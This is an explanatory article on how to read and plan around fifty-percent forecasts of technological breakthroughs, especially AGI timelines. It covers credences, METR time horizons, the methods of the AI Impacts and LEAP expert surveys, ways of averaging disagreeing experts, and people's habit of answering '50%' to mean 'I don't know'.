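# Planning when a technological breakthrough has about a fifty percent chance

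## What a fifty percent forecast says

Technological forecasting estimates whether and when a technology will arrive. Governments use these estimates to set budgets and rules, companies to decide what to build, and individuals to decide what to study. All of them have to commit before anyone knows the answer, and for a technology without close precedent, the best available estimate is often near even odds. Much of the recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI), where forecasters try to estimate when machines will match people across most kinds of mental work. Many of them call this level artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a forecast of this kind is called an AI timeline. It predicts when a milestone will occur, meaning a technological event defined precisely enough for people to agree later whether it has happened.

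People usually summarize a timeline as a single year with a fifty percent chance. This figure is easy to misread because people in the field use "fifty percent" in several ways, and a single year leaves out most of what the forecaster believes.

### Probability for an event that happens once

A 50% chance of heads is easy to picture because anyone can toss the coin again and count, but nobody can rerun the invention of a technology. If probability were just the share of trials in which something happens, a one-off event could only have a probability of 0 or 1. *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, whose frequency of heads is 0 or 1 whether the coin is fair or biased. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and it affects elections and wars as much as inventions.

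The difficulty goes away if probability means a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti tied credence to a price. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a fusion plant supplies a national grid by 2040, and nothing otherwise. Someone with a credence of 0.5 considers $50 a fair price for either buying or selling the ticket. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey had a test for a credence of exactly one half that doesn't use prices. Suppose a person can choose to receive a prize if the event happens, or the same prize if it does not. If she has no preference, her credence is one half.

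Ramsey's test works only for events that the person does not otherwise care about, which limits its use for breakthroughs. An engineer at a gas plant who would lose her job if fusion arrived may prefer the prize that pays on arrival because she wants the insurance, so her choice is weak evidence of how likely she thinks fusion is.

A person's credences in an event and its opposite also have to add up to 100%. Someone who gives 50% to fusion by 2040 and 60% to no fusion by 2040 would pay $50 for a ticket worth $100 if fusion arrives by then and $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. Only one ticket can win, so they would lose $10 either way. But one person can consistently give fusion a 5% chance and another 95%, so a credence also needs some evidence behind it before anyone else should rely on it.

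### Three uses of the same figure

"Fusion has a 50% chance by 2040" is a statement about an event and a year. "The median date for fusion is 2040" sounds like a different claim, but for a consistent forecaster it describes the same point. Picture a curve that shows, for every year, the probability that the milestone has happened by then. A reader can start at 2040 and find 50%, or start at 50% and find 2040. The median date is the year in which the curve reaches 50%. (Real people often give answers that do not fit on one curve, depending on whether the question names the year or the probability.)

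A "50% time horizon" is something else altogether, a measure of how well an AI system performs. The term comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and ran AI agents on all of them, about eight times each. For each agent they then fitted a curve:

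p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and the fitting procedure sets the numbers h and β for that agent. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50%. This makes h the horizon, the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time. That length is measured in human working time, and the agent itself usually finishes much faster.

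A fifty percent success rate can combine tasks that a model reliably completes with tasks that it reliably fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take an expert that long. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When a manager gives it a two-hour job, the result is therefore nearly settled in advance in most cases, but she does not know whether it will be success or failure.

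Converting a horizon into a date requires an assumption about growth. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, and by extending that trend they expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Growth then sped up. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported an increase of about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours, a working month is 3.4 doublings away, which would take two years at the older pace and one year at the newer. Equal multiples also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the data and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

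METR's chart measures neither the arrival of AGI nor the number of jobs that AI can replace, but according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), enthusiasts have treated it as proof that AGI is close, and chief executives have changed strategy because of it. In November 2026, METR's staff updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A long time horizon on work that a computer can check does not necessarily carry over to work that needs judgment.

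A forecast can contain both kinds of percentage. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, asked when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. Here 80% is the model's success rate on the tasks and 50% is the expert's confidence about the date.

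### The spread of arrival dates

A full forecast spreads probability over all the years in which the milestone might arrive. The essay *Broad Timelines*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, works through one such forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. His milestone was AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures date from March 2026 and he has since revised them, but they illustrate the parts of a forecast well.

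His mode, the single most likely year, was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would happen by then. His median was 2030. His 10th percentile, the year by which he saw a 10% chance, was 2027, and his 90th percentile was after 2050. The median was therefore three years after the 10th percentile but more than twenty years before the 90th. Forecasters call that stretch of late years the long right tail. It is to be expected for a hard project, because delays can last decades while the earliest possible finish is today.

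Forethought points out that anyone who heard only "four years" from Kokotajlo would probably have understood something like three to five. Many listeners also treat a named year as a deadline and may declare the forecaster wrong once it passes.

The probabilities for all future years may add up to less than 100%, because the milestone may never happen. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and then for the year if it does. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%. The same calculation gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which puts the year with an even chance in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers. A planner who read "median 2050" in the headline as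 the year with an even chance would be too early by most of a decade.

### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a milestone has a constant hazard of 13% a year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 0.87. The chance of getting through five is 0.87^5, or 0.498, so the chance of arrival within five years is about 50%. The cumulative chance after each of the five years is 13%, 24%, 34%, 43% and 50%. Adding 13 five times would give 65%, which is too high because the 13% applies in a later year only if the event has not already happened.

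With a constant hazard, a long wait does not make the event more likely in the years that follow. If five years pass without it, the chance that it happens in the next five is again 50%, and the median date moves five years later. Radium atoms decay this way. Each has a chance of about 0.0004 of decaying in any year, and so an even chance of lasting some 1,700 years. An atom that has already lasted a thousand years still has an even chance of lasting another 1,700.

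Unlike radium's constant chance of decay, the hazard in Kokotajlo's forecast changes over time. By US presidential term, he gave 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after, and 24% to everything later. Dividing each figure by the probability left when the term begins gives a hazard of 28% for the current term, 49% (35/72) for the next, and 35% (13/37) for the one after. The hazard rises and then falls, which makes sense if a long run of failures is evidence that the problem is harder than it looked. If January 2033 arrives without the milestone or any other news, the forecast implies a 35% chance of reaching it in the next four years, down from 49% at the start of the previous four.

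### What counts as arrival

Changing the definition of the milestone can move the forecast date more than years of new evidence would. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took another two to four decades to respond. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take that long, since software spreads quickly. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months. Still, in one large survey of AI researchers,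 the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Which of these events matters depends on the plan. A security agency has to worry about a dangerous capability as soon as it exists, while an education ministry can watch the labour market.

Defining the milestone carefully makes a forecast easier to settle, but only up to a point. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A panel vote still decides the outcome, with the event counting once more than half agree that such a system exists. Looser definitions become harder to apply as the milestone gets near. Forethought compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain,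 which is easy to see from the valley, but hikers inside the mist cannot tell when they entered it. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* already argued that existing AI should count as AGI.

### Why one outcome settles little

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and it does not arrive by then. The miss does not prove her wrong, just as an arrival would not have proved her right, because she gave both outcomes the same chance. The outcome can still help compare her forecast with another. If a colleague said 90%, he gave a miss only a 10% chance, so the miss favours her forecast over his by five to one. If the milestone had arrived, it would have favoured his forecast by less than two to one.

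Judging an individual forecaster takes many forecasts. She is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so half of the events she gives a 50% chance should happen. Scoring rules measure accuracy by grading each forecast against its outcome. Nobody has such a record for AGI, as Sarma and colleagues note, because no forecast of its arrival has yet come due in a way that anyone could check.

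### Questions for the person who gives the number

A planner who receives a fifty percent forecast should ask who made it and what event it covers. In January 2025, Dario Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. He runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a stake in the answer, though that does not make him wrong. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The two men's dates differ partly because they were forecasting different events.

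A forecast needs two dates, its deadline and the day it was made. On 14 January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

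Finally, it matters what the number is based on. Some people say fifty percent because they have no idea and it sounds fair. Cotra extended METR's trend, got a little under 20 hours, and raised that estimate because recent progress looked faster, so anyone who disagreed could point to the step they would change.

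## How experts are asked for dates and probabilities

People who quote a date for human-level AI are often quoting a survey. Whom the researchers ask, how they word the question and how they combine the answers into one curve can each move the date by years or decades. The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

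### From the invitation to the median date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 round. The team tried to find everyone who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues for AI research (five conferences and a journal). In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people, offering each $50 to take part. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid especially attracting or deterring people with strong views on AI risk. The team received responses from 2,778 people, about 15% of those contacted.

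To keep the survey short, the team gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. The best-known result comes from a question, answered by 1,714 people, about when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

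Each expert gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the experts got fixed-probability questions, which asked in how many years the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got fixed-year questions, which asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Three points leave most of the curve blank, so the team fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. Statisticians often use gamma curves for waiting times. The curve starts at zero, climbs and then levels off toward 100%, and two numbers, its shape and its scale, determine it completely. For each respondent, the team chose the shape and scale that made this sum as small as possible:

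(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the years in the respondent's three pairs, p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the corresponding probabilities, and F is the height of the curve. For example, a respondent might give the median answer to all three fixed-probability questions: 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 that passes through 50% at year 20 nearly matches the other two answers, reaching 10% just before year 5 and 90% around year 53.

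Finally, the team averaged the individual curves for each future year to produce the group's curve, which reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 2047 date therefore comes from an average of fitted curves, and it may not be a year that any researcher named.

The same procedure had given a median date of 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. The median then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

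AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with nearly identical questions, again inviting researchers who had published at top AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the answers in its full title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". At the end of October 2025, Grace still described the results as coming soon, so the answers were at least ten months old before the public could read them. Because AI changes so quickly, a planner should date a survey by when people answered it.

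### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts deliberately asks about the same thing in several ways. If respondents have a settled forecast, the format of the question should not change it.

The question format makes a large difference. Researchers who had to name the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median answer of 20 years. Those who were given fixed years and asked for the probability gave a median of only 30% for 20 years, and their median reached 50% only for the question about 40 years. After curve fitting and averaging, the first format gives 17 years and the second gives 34, or roughly 2040 and 2057. Chance cannot explain this difference, because AI Impacts assigned the formats at random and fixed-year questions also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

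The effect also appears with nearer, more familiar milestones. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same pattern in the raw answers about retail salespeople. In the fixed-year group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. In the fixed-probability group, which was asked when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents gave a year before 2043.

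The published 2047 date combines answers from both question formats. Someone who wants an earlier or later date can quote just one half of the sample and still report the survey accurately.

A second comparison shows an even larger gap. AI Impacts asked a separate group of 774 researchers about the "full automation of labor", which means that for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years after the date for all tasks. This is hard to make sense of, because occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation that way too. Yet the gap exceeded sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

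But the two questions differed in more than one word. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than people asked about "every task" in the abstract. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. Grace and colleagues do not know which of these differences matters.

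They also used a third method, asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then extending that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years. The direct questions had given 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations, so this method supports the earlier date. However, it assumes a steady pace, and most respondents thought progress had sped up.

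For very small probabilities, wording can matter even more. In an experiment that Grace describes, non-experts estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace notes that researchers have seen an effect of this size only once, and that AI researchers are more used to numbers than the participants.

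### Choosing a curve and an average

After the experts have answered, the analyst still has decisions to make. Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data, changing these decisions one at a time to see which affect the result.

The gamma curve fit many individuals' answers poorly. It has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. For most people the misfit is small. For perhaps one in seven it is severe, because the fitting method treats an error of five percentage points as equally bad near 50% and near 99%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which is 777 times the person's stated odds. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the group's curve hardly changed.

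The type of average matters more. AI Impacts uses the mean, which gives full weight to small groups with extreme views. If a fifth of respondents see almost no chance of full automation for centuries, the mean cannot rise much above 80% in that time, even if everyone else is certain. The median is the middle probability at each date, however far away the others are, so it starts lower than the mean, climbs faster and overtakes it.

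Adamczewski also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, weighting the two questions equally. His figures below are the years in which the group's curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

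His date for occupations, 2110, differs slightly from the published 2116. Most of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from pooling the two questions. When he kept them apart, his method and the original one gave similar median dates. The choice of average mainly changes the ends of the curve, especially the 80% point, which for occupations had been more than 800 years away.

Whether to pool the questions depends on whether they describe the same milestone. If they do, it is odd to report only the date for all tasks or only the date for all occupations. Yet among seven academic articles that cited either date, Adamczewski found that six gave only the date for tasks and none gave only the date for occupations. If respondents understood the questions differently, 2073 combines forecasts of two different milestones and is not a forecast of either. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling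 is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

His firmest recommendation is to show how far the experts disagree. The narrow band around the average curve in the published chart shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, though some readers may take it for the range of opinion. The band shrinks as more people answer, even if they agree no better than before. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. Even the middle half of the respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%.

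### An average of fifty percent can hide a split

Suppose ten engineers estimate the chance that a new kind of battery will be on sale by 2035. If all ten say 50%, the average is 50%. If five say 10% and five say 90%, the average is also 50%, although none of them thinks the chances are even. In the first case, the engineers agree that the outcome is uncertain, or each is using 50% to mean "I don't know". In the second case, half of them must be badly mistaken about something, and it may be possible to find out what.

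The difference can be measured. If p is one expert's probability and the group's mean is m, then

m × (1 − m) = average of p × (1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the total uncertainty in the mean forecast. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that individual experts express, and the second is their disagreement. When all ten experts say 50%, the total is 0.25, all of it from individual uncertainty. When five say 10% and five say 90%, the total is still 0.25, but individual uncertainty contributes only 0.09 and disagreement contributes 0.16, or 64% of the total.

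The 2023 survey contains a real split of this sort. Adamczewski used respondents' curves to plot their probabilities for the automation of all occupations by 2080 and by 2100. He found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so an average between the clusters is close to very few respondents' views.

On other questions, researchers disagree widely without forming two camps. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 researchers from the 2023 survey. The researchers' median for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points, so by the formula above, disagreement between researchers accounts for about 39% of the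 total uncertainty, and the researchers' own individual uncertainty accounts for the other 61%.

Analysts who need a single number can take the mean or the median of the probabilities, or they can average the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 90% is 9 to 1 and 10% is 1 to 9. To average the odds of ten people, the analyst multiplies them, takes the tenth root and converts the result back into a probability.

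| Answers from ten engineers | Mean | Median | Averaged odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 10%, five at 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Six at 10%, four at 90% | 42% | 10% | 39% |
| Five at 1%, five at 90% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 23% |

The median, the mean and the averaged odds all give 50% when the group is evenly split. The median drops to 10% when a single engineer changes sides, which makes it a poor summary of a divided group. With an even number of people, the median of 50% is also an artefact of taking the midpoint between the two middle answers. The mean barely changes when the sceptics go from 10% to 1%, although they now consider the battery about a tenth as likely. The averaged odds change a lot, which is appropriate if the sceptics have reasons for being so sure but not if they are overconfident.

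Averaging odds also fails when anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, because one such answer determines the group's result. Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave those answers, so Adamczewski could not use the method for his main result. He could use it if he first moved the extreme answers inward, and he found that the ordinary mean roughly matches averaged odds when answers below 10% are raised to 10% and answers above 90% are lowered to 90%. This adjustment discards a lot of opinion, since AI Impacts had asked half the sample for the dates by which they expected a 10% and a 90% chance.

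When a group of experts is divided, none of the three numbers can replace the list of their answers, so someone deciding whether to build a battery factory should ask to see the list.

### Who answers, and who does not

The most common objection to the AI Impacts surveys is that about 85% of the people contacted did not take part. One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk never opened the survey and would have answered differently. On dates, Sarma and colleagues worry that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

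Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but led her to expect only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. A comparable recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. These comparisons rebut the charge that the team did a poor job, but the missing 85% could still bias the results. If the people who didn't respond would have given a probability 10 percentage points lower, on average, than those who did, the average for everyone contacted would be 8.5 points lower than the published one.

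Grace's evidence about who took part is more useful. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few people can have quit in protest over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Among people who had given the subject little or no thought, the median for extinction or similar was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so a large turnout of AI safety enthusiasts cannot explain that figure.

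That check covers only risk, and no equally direct check rules out a bias in the dates. The one clue to such a bias is that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than the others did. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier. Women were about two-thirds as likely as average to respond, but they made up roughly a tenth of the people contacted, so this can have had little effect.

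Whom a survey asks can affect its results far more than nonresponse within one group. In a survey by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), *The AI expectations gap*, 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff know more about the technology, but they also work for a company that sells it. A planner cannot tell from the answers how much of the gap comes from each.

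Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that knowing a field is different from being able to forecast it. Their respondents are experts in AI research, but few have any practice in predicting when events will happen. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compiles recent forecasts in which AI experts underestimated the pace of progress, though they did better than the most accurate general forecasters.

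### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same people repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Each wave includes new questions and sometimes repeats old ones. The experts on the panel include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys superforecasters (people selected for their exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the general public.

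When AI Impacts reports a new date, some of the change could come from a different set of researchers answering. If the same people answer each time, a change in the average is more likely to mean that they changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute could compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. It asked them how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, where electricity is an 8, the "technology of the century". The share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

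The spring 2026 wave included the forecast of AGI before 2100. The institute's definition sets the threshold at 90th-percentile professionals, but a footnote in the same report defines the milestone as the first commercial system to beat *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a profession is well above the 90th percentile, so a reader who sees only the footnote will think the experts were forecasting a more capable system than they were.

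The experts' median answers were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, an even chance that it arrives by 2050. Together, these answers imply that the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This happens when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so assuming a straight line between the two years, the overall median date is about 2057.

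For a single person who gave all of these answers, the straight line would be the only approximation in the calculation. For a group, there is another, because the person with the median probability need not be the person with the median date. In a panel of three, one member might give a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 and a conditional median of 2050, the second 80% and 2080, and the third 40% and 2035. The medians are again 80% and 2050, so the shortcut would give a date in the 2050s. But the first member reaches an even chance soon after 2050, the second only after 2080, and the third does not reach one this century, so the median of their own dates is later than 2080. The institute could avoid this error by working out each panelist's overall date before taking the median.

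LEAP's medians also don't show how widely the experts disagreed. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the panel's early results, the institute asked what share of U.S. sales of newly approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts forecast 50%, and the least optimistic quarter forecast 10%.

Another difficulty arises when the panel itself judges what happened. In an early wave, the institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of panelists would say that each one best matched reality. The average answer for the fastest scenario was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the scenario's probability. But an expert who is almost certain that AI will progress at a moderate pace might still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. She would answer 25% while giving the rapid scenario itself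 a chance close to zero. The institute reworded its report after a critic who writes as titotal objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

The AGI question also depends on a panel vote, but it avoids that mistake by asking for the chance that the vote succeeds. The answer is a real probability, but of a successful vote rather than of AGI itself. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, followed by a decade of argument over whether it has arrived, should answer 2055.

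### Structured protocols

In an ordinary survey, people answer once, alone, and every answer counts equally. Engineers and risk analysts often use more demanding procedures when they need judgments on matters such as dam failure.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method at Delft University of Technology for weighting experts by how well they do on a test. Besides the questions that matter, each expert answers questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, usually with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below it. The analyst then checks whether, over many questions, the truth falls outside the low and high values about one time in ten, and whether the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. Experts who do well on both checks get more weight, and those who do badly on the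 first check may get none.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies on discussion instead. The experts first write down their judgments in private. A facilitator then shows these judgments to the group and leads a discussion of the differences. Finally, the experts agree on the probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. This lets people who still disagree settle on one distribution, but a forceful colleague can influence the result, which also depends heavily on the facilitator.

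The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private estimates with discussion. Each expert studies the question, makes a private estimate, sees the others' anonymous estimates, and discusses the reasons for them. Each then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these second estimates. The protocol doesn't require consensus, which preserves the range of opinion.

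The best-tested of these ideas is performance weighting. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 studies that had used his method. They used most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines accuracy with the narrowness of the ranges. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights did somewhat better on accuracy alone. Cooke was evaluating a method he invented, although the data are open to others.

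Applying this to AGI would require test questions, and LEAP already produces some. In April 2026 it asked experts for the longest software task on which any model would reach 80% success by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours, up from a baseline of 1.5, and within three weeks METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours. A few dozen questions like this would be enough to compute weights. But the weights would favor experts who are good at forecasting benchmarks a few months ahead, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasting an event that may be decades away.

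Experts can still disagree after discussion and repeated rounds of questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. When the experts picked the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for the next five years, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

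## When "fifty-fifty" means "I don't know"

In everyday English, "it's fifty-fifty" can mean that the chances are even or that the speaker has no idea. Psychologists have found that when surveys ask for a number, people also answer "50%" to mean they have no idea.

In surveys of the 1990s, suspiciously many people answered 50 when researchers asked for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess to open-ended questions, where people supply their own number. In interviews, people who thought aloud while answering often said "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty, without a number in mind. The excess vanished when the researchers offered a scale with explicit options.

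*What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) shows that answers of 50% are common in large American household surveys. In 1998, 32% of 18,884 people gave a 50% chance of double-digit inflation within the next ten years or so. In 2006, 24% of 16,754 people gave a 50% chance of a major depression, and 23% gave the same chance that share prices would rise over the next year. Some of these people surely meant it, and an even chance that shares will rise is a defensible forecast. But American inflation was low in 1998, which made a 50% chance of double-digit inflation hard to defend.

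Gouret also estimated how many answers of 50% carried no information, using a survey from 1999 to 2001 about a $1,000 investment in a stock fund. Interviewers first asked for the lowest and highest values the investment might have a year later, then for the chance that it would be worth more than a certain amount. Someone who had answered $600 and $1,100, for example, was asked about $500. Since $600 was their lowest value, they should have said close to 100%, so 50% made no sense. By this test, at least 65% of the 50s carried no information. The share may be lower elsewhere, because the test worked only on questions where 50% was a strange answer. People with no real forecast also gave other round numbers, and 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers.

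### What adds to the excess and what reduces it

In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) found, in a large sample of adolescents and adults, that people said 50 more often when asked about the risk to one individual than when asked about the percentage of a population. They also said it more often about events that felt beyond their control. Children, less educated adults and people who struggled with numbers were the most likely to say it. A forecast of a breakthrough concerns a single event that most forecasters cannot control, and both features encourage a 50.

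Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether they had given a good estimate or did not know. People who had said 50 were more likely than others to say that they did not know. The "don't know" answers were also less closely related to people's age, illnesses and visits to specialists, which suggests that less thought went into them. A liking for round numbers is a simpler explanation for the 50s, and answers do pile up at 0 and 100 too, but it does not explain why people who said 50 were more likely to say they did not know.

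An explicit scale helps, though less than the first studies suggested. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (*Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, 2018) asked 5,366 Dutch adults eighteen questions about illness and death, and randomly assigned them to different ways of answering. 50s made up 13% of the answers when people typed a number and 9% when they clicked on a line from 0% to 100%, after rounding to whole numbers, so the line removed about a third of them. (Without rounding the figure for the line is 3%, but it recorded two decimal places, so even people aiming for 50 often missed it.) The line did not make the answers less informative, and a few became more so. For example, the stated risk of catching flu without a vaccination correlated at 0.38 with getting vaccinated in the following months when people used the line, compared with 0.27 when they typed.

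Expressing forecasts in words brings back the 50% answers. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that when one of them asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Mandel and Irwin (2021) found in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* that readers often take terms such as "likely" and "unlikely" to mean 50%. Their 1,202 participants read a fictional intelligence assessment about 1,000 displaced civilians and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. An answer of 50% was never correct, because the assessment used terms from a NATO scale on which "likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%.

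| What participants read | Share answering exactly 50% |
|---|---|
| Words only | 23.3% |
| Words with numbers | 5.5% |
| Numbers only | 2.6% |

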